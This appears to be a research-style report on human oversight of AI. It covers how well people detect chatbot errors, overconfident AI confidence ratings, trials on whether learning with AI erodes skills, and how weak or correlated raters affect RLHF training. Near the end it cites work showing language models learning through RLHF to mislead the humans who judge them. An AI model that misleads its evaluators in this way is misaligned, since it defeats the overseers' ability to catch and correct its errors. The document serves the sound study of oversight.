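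However, the advice was almost always wrong by design. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that are rarely described in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong, so that following the AI couldn't be a good strategy. Participants had no way of knowing this, and anyone who had found chatbots reliable before had some reason to trust this one. With an AI that is usually right, answering nearly every question could be sensible.

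Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. The fall from 35% to 1% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen with an accurate system, but it shows that people can stop saying "I don't know" when an overseer most needs to say it. An oversight scheme that relies on judges to report their doubts could receive almost no reports.

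### The chatbot's own confidence

If people judging an AI's answers can't tell which ones are doubtful, the AI's own confidence ratings might help. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 cases on Indian contract law in early 2026. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, cite the law supporting it and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

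| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all cases, including those the chatbots got right. The figures are much worse as shares of the errors alone. A lawyer who reviewed only verdicts with confidence below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19.

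One case involved a buyer who hired someone else to complete a deal after the seller broke the contract. Under a 2018 amendment, the buyer had to give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before doing so. Perplexity's answer instead included a made-up seven-day period for the seller to fix the breach. A law student who hadn't studied the amendment would have little reason to question this.

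John and colleagues probably made the chatbots sound more certain by telling them to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict. The researchers also don't report how often the chatbots were right when their confidence was 9 or 10, so the results can't show how well calibrated the chatbots were overall. A chatbot could do better with different instructions, but its users would need to test this before relying on its confidence.

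An AI's unreliable confidence can also affect the judge's confidence. Koch describes *As Confidence Aligns*, a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone. An organisation that combined the AI's confidence with the judge's might therefore count the same mistaken certainty twice. Recording the judge's confidence before showing them the AI's would avoid this.

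Experience with invented citations may be a better prompt for checking. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations reported checking citations more often than those who never had (4.2 compared with 2.8 on a five-point scale). These are self-reports, and students who check more will also find more invented citations, so it isn't clear which came first.

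### Sending doubtful verdicts to an expert

Suppose two judges each give verdicts on the same 100 AI answers, and both get the same 75 right. An expert, who we assume is never wrong, reviews every verdict that the judge is less than 80% sure of.

| | Calibrated judge | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 50 easier verdicts (45 right) | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence in the 50 harder verdicts (30 right) | 60% | 85% |
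| Verdicts sent to the expert | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts that the expert corrects | 20 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Right verdicts after review | 95 | 75 |

The overconfident judge is 90% sure on average but right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points. ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' second study overestimated their scores by slightly more, 19 percentage points.

This kind of overconfidence is fixable because the judge is still less sure of the harder verdicts. The organisation could send the expert every verdict in which the judge is less than 90% confident, and get the same 95 right verdicts. To find the right cut-off, it would first have to test the judge on questions with known answers that are about as hard as the real ones. Such questions may be difficult to find for an AI that outperforms every expert.

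Changing the cut-off doesn't help if the judge is no more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones. A judge who is 75% sure of every verdict and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but gives no hint about which verdicts are wrong. The expert could only pick verdicts to review at random, and reviewing half of them would correct about 12 or 13 of the 25 errors in 100 verdicts.

The people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments were closer to this judge than to the calibrated judge in the table. Their AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.70 for the calibrated judge. If confidence in right and wrong verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width, an expert who reviewed the least confident half of their verdicts would correct about 16 of the 25 errors. That would leave about nine errors, instead of the five left after the same amount of review for the calibrated judge.

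## Does relying on a chatbot weaken the ability to check it?

An organisation can send doubtful verdicts to an expert only if it has experts, and many future experts are now learning their subjects with a chatbot at hand. Learners who rely on AI may practise less, and so know less and be worse at catching its mistakes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Users have to check AI's work because it is fallible, and the paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, warns that people who never learn the underlying skill may be unable to.

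Researchers have often tested whether relying on AI leaves people knowing less, by letting some learners practise with AI and then giving everyone the same test without it. There is only indirect evidence that knowing less makes people worse at checking AI. For example, very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, but this isn't a comparison of people who learned with AI and people who learned without it.

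Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do without AI before a period of using it, and K₁ for what they can do without it afterwards. The change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

and the effect of the AI is the average ΔK of people who used it minus the average ΔK of people who didn't. Scores that learners get with the AI's help don't enter into this at all, and they can rise while K₁ falls.

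The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes "deskilling", where an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", where a novice never becomes good. Most of the trials involved people learning something new, so a "loss" usually means they learned less than they would have without AI.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

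The classes differed only in what pupils could use while practising. One group had notes and a textbook. A second had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. These instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
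|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no significant difference) |

(The scores for the two GPT groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effect.)

When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils simply asked it for the answer. They might have done badly in the exam because the chatbot misled them, or because it did their practice for them.

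To separate these explanations, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. They estimated that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points out of 100 on a problem it always answered correctly, and lowered them by about 9 points on one where it always made a logical error. Pupils evidently accepted many wrong answers. In the exam, however, the loss was not significantly larger on problems where GPT Base had made more logical errors. The researchers concluded that the loss came mainly from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch".

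That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The same estimates imply that an error-free GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and a loss of 3.5 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero in this trial. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so comparing it with GPT Base can't separate the effects of the two changes.

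### When the AI is always right

Experiments with an accurate AI offer a better test of the crutch explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% vs. 11%).

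The way the researchers filtered their data probably exaggerated this gap. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this filter removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

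Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone a short pretest without AI and filtering on the results. This excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6 (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, supported the same conclusion.

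People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the control group may have learned more from practising, or people with the AI may have lost the habit of trying, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Which explanation is right matters for oversight, because an overseer who has stopped trying might start again when the stakes are high, but one who never learned the subject can't make up for it with effort.

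*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) also used an AI that was never wrong. In the experiment, 124 adults worked on puzzles that required putting six objects in order by following logical clues. During the middle part, some could spend points to have the AI reveal where an object belonged. When everyone worked alone afterwards, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered help for only a few points took 112 seconds per puzzle, versus 92 seconds for those who had no AI.

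People who spent more time reasoning alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests didn't predict improvement. But they couldn't randomise how hard people thought, so more determined people may have both thought longer and learned more.

### Programmers and debugging

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the participants had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

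The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research. This difference of 17 percentage points is much larger than the 17% drop in the Turkish trial, which was a relative figure equal to about 5 points. The AI group was not significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin chose questions on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise code written by AI. The groups differed most on debugging and least on reading code. The debugging gap makes sense, since people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

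The debugging result is the most direct evidence here that learning with AI could make people worse at checking its work. But the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis behind it, and debugging was only one of three topics in a 14-question quiz. Judging AI work also involves more than diagnosing a known bug.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the AI.

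| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
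| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who handed the checking to the AI scored lowest, even though they spent the longest on the tasks. There were only four of them, which is weak evidence, and the people who struggled most may have asked for the most help. But a programmer who writes code by hand can still learn little about finding errors if the AI finds them all.

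### A button in a chess program

A quiz given right after a short task can't show whether a loss lasts or whether people learn to use AI more sparingly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports on a longer study, in which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess-club students through 12 weeks of training. All the students trained on the same program, which alerted them at key moments that a strong move was available. Half also had a button that revealed the best move.

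Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students without it. A difference remained in follow-up tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, even though they knew that pressing it was bad for their chess. The loss in learning was smaller for more motivated students, but no smaller for stronger players than for beginners.

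Students in this trial who had the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. Playing fewer games probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%, but these students gained only 30%. The researchers found that the harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

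Both groups had AI, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. The trial therefore shows that students learned less with answers on demand than with alerts alone, but it does not show that they would have learned more without AI.

### A trial in which learners gained

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States and assigned each a topic that most knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing with CRISPR. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tool as well as ordinary sources, and the other half only ordinary sources. Then everyone took a test without help.

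Students without access to AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and students with access scored 6.7 points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later, all of them took a longer test with new questions, again without AI. Students who had had access still scored 5.1 points higher, about three quarters of the original gain. They also wrote clearer and more relevant essays in the second session, when nobody could use AI.

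This compares students who were allowed to use AI with students who were not, and only about two thirds of those allowed used the ChatGPT account provided. The effect on those who used it was presumably larger, and Contractor and Reyes estimate it at 0.40 standard deviations on the first test.

Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and the researchers estimate that this cheating accounts for up to a third of the gain on that test. The second test is therefore better evidence of learning.

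AI access didn't change how long students worked, but with it they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory might use AI to finish sooner, and could then learn less overall even if they learned more per minute.

The gains also varied between students. Those with the lowest college grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing, about 0.05 standard deviations. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) likewise found that language models widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge. If this holds in general, the people who most need to improve before they can check an AI may learn the least from it.

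### Why the trials disagree

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui) reports another trial, in which 120 business students in Brazil studied artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5% and the others averaged 68.5%. The reported statistics suggest that only about 85 of the 120 took the test, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

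| Trial | What researchers compared | Later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 that gave answers, or notes and textbook only | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 that gave hints, or notes and textbook only | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 with the solutions, or no AI | −0.19 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o, or no AI | −0.74 SD |
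| Barcaui | ChatGPT, or traditional study | −0.68 SD |
| Chess training | Best moves on demand, or alerts only | 30% improvement, compared with 64% |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI and ordinary sources, or ordinary sources only | +0.27 SD |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The studies disagree partly because the AI did different things for learners. The Turkish pupils practised solving problems and then took an exam on very similar ones, so a chatbot that solved the practice problems did the work that was supposed to prepare them. At Middlebury, ChatGPT mainly saved students time on writing, but the test covered facts and concepts. Students could let the AI draft a paragraph and use the time to read, which was better preparation for the test. Barcaui's result is harder to explain this way, because his students were also learning facts and concepts.

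Using AI doesn't always harm programming skills either. Contractor and Reyes cite an earlier experiment in which learners with AI did 0.41 standard deviations better at modifying code a week later.

How helpful a chatbot looks also depends on what the control group gets. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help. People with ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, while people without help gained 1.85%. Almost any competent help would probably look good compared with no help. The Turkish control group had a textbook and notes, which made for a harder comparison, and students with GPT Tutor did no better than that group.

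A third explanation is that learners do well when they ask AI for explanations and badly when they ask for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write for them produced better essays while they had it, but the advantage was gone a week later.

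But learners chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested from the start. Liu and colleagues' data show how this kind of self-selection can distort a comparison. The 12% of the AI group who said they had never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so the AI can't have caused the difference. The pretest hadn't shown a difference between them, perhaps because it contained only three easy problems.

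Gains on the Middlebury test also differed little between the two kinds of user. After a week, the estimated gain was 0.29 standard deviations for students who had used ChatGPT to support their own work and 0.19 for those who had used it to do the work for them. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The stronger evidence comes from trials in which researchers decided what kind of help learners could get. GPT Tutor avoided the loss that GPT Base caused, and chess students learned more without the button that revealed moves. The chess result is cleaner because both groups had the same accurate chess engine. Withholding answers therefore seems to help, even if learners who choose explanations would have done well anyway.

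### Hints, feedback and habits

Researchers have tried other ways to use AI to support practice without replacing it. Contractor and Reyes cite trials in which teacher-guided practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations. In another trial they cite, a tutor based on the course text raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations. Fan describes an experiment in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts. Most of their skills improved, by about 0.98 standard deviations.

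Making learners do all the thinking isn't always best. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, an AI gave some students specific instructions for improving their work and others only questions to reflect on. Students who got instructions had about three times the odds of revising their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

Even hints can do harm. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports an experiment with 121 physics students, some of whom received hints recommended by AI. Among the top third of students, the hints lowered scores for self-regulated learning, meaning how well students plan and monitor their own study, by 0.48 standard deviations. The hints had no significant effect on other students. The top third was only 41 people, so the result may not replicate. But a judge also needs the habit of monitoring their own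 understanding, and an exam on the subject wouldn't show whether they had lost that habit.

### What the meta-analyses add

In a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across randomised experiments. Fan cites two larger estimates, 0.7 for the effect of ChatGPT on students' performance and 0.42 for AI in mathematics education (95% credible interval 0.13 to 0.72). All three estimates are positive, which seems to contradict the worry that AI makes people learn less.

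There are good reasons to distrust the larger figures. The mathematics meta-analysis found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power. Some researchers also warn against mistaking performance with AI for learning, since a good score earned while using a chatbot doesn't show that the student knows more.

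Small studies can exaggerate losses just as easily. Shen and Tamkin's trial had 26 people in each group. At that size, an estimate has to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to count as significant, so a trial that finds a smaller effect looks like a failure. Their last pilot, with 20 people, found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, and their main trial found 0.74. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell from 0.42 to 0.19 when they improved the design. The true effect of an answer-giving chatbot may well be closer to the 0.2 found in larger trials than to the 0.7 found in smaller ones.

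*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* looked for reasons why results differ and found no significant difference by subject, course length, AI platform or model version. The model comparison was between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the far stronger systems of late 2026. A more accurate chatbot would give pupils fewer wrong answers to copy, but it could also do more of their practice for them.

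An average gain of 0.18 is also a poor prediction for any particular learner, because it combines results from tutors that make students do the work and chatbots that do it for them. An overseer's training could involve either kind.

### Years of use

The trials last from minutes to a few months, while people may rely on AI throughout their education. Observational studies cover longer periods, but they usually lack data on who used AI.

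One such study used 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. According to Fan, their scores fell on supervised tests of what they had retained but rose on unsupervised tests. FutureEd notes that the changes grew over nearly three years and disappeared when students worked under supervision. It is hard to think of an explanation other than AI, although the researchers couldn't see students' other screens or windows.

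*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people on the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, those with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly after ChatGPT's release, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. These users may have used AI to practise better, or they may have kept improving anyway.

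Experience may partly protect workers from losing skills when they rely on AI. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than a control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, so AI may have helped some of them learn while others relied on it instead of learning.

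In interviews with junior software developers reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research and trial and error. They had largely stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something. Their questions were now closer to "is this good enough?", and they still needed someone more experienced to make that judgment.

### From knowing less to checking worse

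None of the trials above gave people a set of AI answers after the AI-assisted practice and measured how many of the wrong ones they rejected. Researchers often measure how well people perform unaided, but rarely how well they later detect AI errors.

The size of the missing effect would depend on how much knowledge contributes to judgement. Suppose that learning with AI changes a person's knowledge by a standard deviations, and that one standard deviation of knowledge is worth b units of d′, the measure of how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. If AI affects judgement only through knowledge, then

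change in d′ = a × b.

The trials estimate a, but nobody has measured b in people whose knowledge differs because of AI. A judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias either way has a detection rate of 69%. If b were 0.5, the loss in the Turkish trial (0.19 standard deviations) would lower that rate to about 67%, and the loss in the programming trial (0.74) would lower it to about 62%. A gain like the one at Middlebury would raise it to about 71%.

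Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may also have learned where it tends to fail, and could be better at catching its errors despite knowing less about the subject. Or they may have got used to accepting its answers. The engineering students who used AI more gave fewer correct verdicts, but that correlation can't show whether AI use was the cause.

The Turkish pupils' practice scores show that they copied wrong answers while they had the chatbot, but the scores don't show that using it had made them worse at noticing errors, either.

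Yao cites a medical study that comes closer to answering this question. It found that after hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors' rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. A doctor who overlooks more adenomas would presumably also be less likely to notice when an AI overlooks one, but nobody tested that. The study also only compared rates before and after AI was introduced, so other changes at the hospitals could have caused the drop.

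### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test the link with students starting a statistics course. The students would first solve some problems alone and then judge a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong. The researchers would then randomly assign them to practise for a term with no AI, with a chatbot that gives answers or with one that gives only hints. Random assignment would keep stronger students from skewing the comparison by choosing explanations.

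Two weeks after the course, all students would take two tests without AI. In one, they would solve problems. In the other, they would accept or reject, say, 60 new AI answers, 20 of them wrong, and state their confidence in each verdict. Experts would establish the correct verdicts in advance. Some of the errors should be mistakes that a strong chatbot made itself, since planted ones may be easier to spot. Half of the answers could come from the chatbot that students had practised with and half from an unfamiliar one, to test whether familiarity with a chatbot makes students trust it more or spot its mistakes better.

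The judging test would give each student a d′ and a cut-off, which would show whether practising with answers had made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more trusting. Comparing d′ with scores on the problem-solving test would suggest how much of any difference in d′ came from knowing less, although students' knowledge would not be randomly assigned.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

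16 / δ²

people. That is about 30 if the effect on checking is as large as the loss in the programming trial, but more than 440 if it is as large as the one in the Turkish trial, and 1,600 if it is only 0.1. The judging test at the start would help. If its results had a correlation of 0.7 with those of the final test, researchers could manage with about half as many people.

Researchers running a term-long study would also have to keep the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 25 to 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings didn't solve the problem. The practice being studied would probably have to take place in supervised sessions.

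Researchers could start more cheaply by adding a judging task to trials they already plan to run. In a trial like the Turkish one, pupils could end each exam by marking ten chatbot solutions, some of them wrong.

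## What happens if an AI is trained on judgments like these?

A judge who misses 85% of errors can still train an AI to make fewer of them, as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. But a judge who catches far more errors can make an AI worse if they prefer some kind of wrong answer to the right one. So we can't tell from students' detection rates alone whether training on such judgments would help. The answer also depends on how closely the people who rate AI answers resemble students.

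### Students and paid raters

Many raters are generalists on low pay. In a 2025 survey for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity found that 160 US data workers had a median pay of $15 an hour. They recruited through worker networks and social media, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The Guardian interviewed ten people who had rated Google's AI for a contractor, GlobalLogic. Their pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters", some of whom have doctorates. The article is reprinted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers.

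Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". These workers are therefore examples of the people who judge AI answers, but their judgments may not be used to train Gemini.

Developers also hire professionals, who are paid much more. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI to do their old jobs, the industry worried that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound smart without becoming reliable. Companies now pay professionals to write ideal answers and long lists of criteria for good work, and a single task can take hours. Mercor, a start-up that sells such data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer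 Jobs* (2026) puts the median advertised rate in early December 2026 at $50 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 or more.

| | Students in the experiments | Paid raters | Likely effect on raters' detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Usually to learn or solve something | To judge every answer | Higher |
| Pay | Sometimes a small bonus | Hourly, and some lose pay if they overrun | Higher for professionals, unclear for generalists |
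| Time | Often their own pace | Minutes for many generalists, hours for some professionals | Lower for generalists, higher for professionals |
| Selection | Beginners in one subject | Anyone from a novice to a specialist | Higher on average, but uneven |
| Tools | Sometimes a textbook or search engine | Often a search engine, sometimes a way to run code | Similar, or higher for code |
| Frequency of errors | Set by the researchers in most cases | Varies, and raters often compare two answers | Unclear |

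Lack of time is probably the generalists' biggest handicap. One of Google's raters told the Guardian that her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had target times, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes instructions for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, that didn't ask for a thorough check and let raters rely on what they knew or a "quick web search". One training example was about doses of a blood-pressure drug.

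Many raters also judge subjects they don't know. Google's contractors could once skip a prompt that required expertise they lacked. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that a later rule instead required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One super rater said he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics with "no knowledge" of either. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

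The note is a good idea if somebody acts on it, because people who get advice from an AI rarely make this kind of admission. A rater who knows no astrophysics is otherwise in much the same position as a beginner who asks a chatbot about a p-value.

It is harder to say how the frequency of errors affects raters. A rater who judges one answer at a time may become lenient when errors are rare. A rater who picks the better of two answers can't become lenient in this way, but if both contain the same mistake, the choice carries no information about it.

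Most paid raters probably have detection rates between the 15% in the statistics lesson and the engineering students' 92.1%, so the two figures are useful as low and high cases.

### How much a weak judge can teach

The statistics lesson has no known false alarm rate, so suppose it was 5%. These judges would approve 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. The difference is the training signal, the extra approval that an AI gets for being right:

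J = (1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f,

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here J is 0.10. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

A signal this small is hard even to detect. For an 80% chance of showing that judges approve right answers more often than wrong ones, a researcher needs about

7.84 × [d(1 − d) + f(1 − f)] / J²

ratings of each kind of answer. That is about 140 ratings of right answers and 140 of wrong ones, compared with about four of each for judges like the engineering students.

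When a rater compares two answers, J also determines how often they pick the right one. Suppose they pick the answer they have no objection to, and toss a coin if they object to both or neither. They then pick the right answer with probability (1 + J)/2.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 15% | 92.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% (assumed) | 21.1% |
| Training signal, J | 0.10 | 0.71 |
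| Right answer preferred to a wrong one | 55% | 86% |
| Wrong answers among those approved, starting from 20% | 18.3% | 2.4% |

Under the reward formula used for RLHF, right answers score only 0.2 higher than wrong ones if raters prefer them 55% of the time, and 1.8 higher if raters prefer them 86% of the time.

One round of review by the weaker judges barely helps, but developers can repeat it. Suppose an AI writes many answers, a judge reviews each one once, and the developer trains the AI to write answers in the same proportions as the approved ones. Each round multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.85/0.95. After ten rounds, 7.6% of answers are wrong, and after 50 rounds, about 0.1%.

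Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion for a training method that developers actually use. The method, group relative policy optimisation, has a model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers, their simplified model gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The share of wrong answers falls if J is above zero, stays the same if J is zero and rises if J is below zero. With the rates in the table, the weaker judges would take about four times as long as the stronger ones, but the AI would end up equally accurate.

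Rad and colleagues also trained a small language model to write Python code while corrupting its rewards by controlled amounts. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. That is encouraging for weak judges, but the artificial mistakes were spread randomly across wrong programs, and people's mistakes often aren't random.

### Ten judges instead of one

An organisation could also have several people judge each answer. Suppose ten judges work independently, each with the rates of the low case, and one objection is enough to reject an answer. All ten accept a wrong answer with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so together they catch about 80% of errors. They also reject about 40% of right answers, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 60%. If 20% of the original answers are wrong, 7.6% of the accepted ones are wrong.

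Averaging the verdicts of enough judges discards fewer right answers. With 100 independent judges, a right answer gets about 95 approvals, give or take 2, and a wrong one gets about 85, give or take 4. A cut-off of around 91 approvals would separate them fairly well. A tired judge may miss a wrong answer, and another may misread a right one and reject it, but such mistakes largely cancel out over 100 people.

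Adding judges doesn't correct a misconception they all share. If every judge believes that a p-value is the chance that the null hypothesis is true, 100 judges will approve the chatbot's false definition as readily as one would, and their agreement will make the wrong verdict look more certain.

Suppose four fifths of the errors look exactly like right answers to every judge, so each judge rejects them 5% of the time. To keep the average detection rate at 15%, each judge must reject the remaining fifth 55% of the time. Ten judges, any of whom can reject an answer, now catch 52% of errors instead of 80%, while still rejecting 40% of right answers. Of the answers they accept, 16.7% are wrong. With one judge, 18.3% would be wrong, so almost all of the gain from using ten is gone. Adding more judges can't bring the figure below 16.7%, because the ten already catch nearly every error that judges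 can tell apart from a right answer.

Real judges seem to share mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten computing and electronics students judged AI-written programs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with whether the program was right. If correctness were the only reason they agreed, the correlation between two students would be about 0.49², or 0.24, so they must have agreed for other reasons too, perhaps because they tested programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program that fails only on unusual inputs would pass them all.

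These figures imply a correlation of about 0.51 between two students' verdicts on programs that are all right or all wrong. When judges' verdicts have a correlation of ρ in this sense, averaging n of them removes as much noise as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent verdicts. Ten such students would be worth 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand would still be worth fewer than two. This is a rough calculation from one small group, but it suggests that a second judge who checks programs differently could be worth more than eight who check them the same way.

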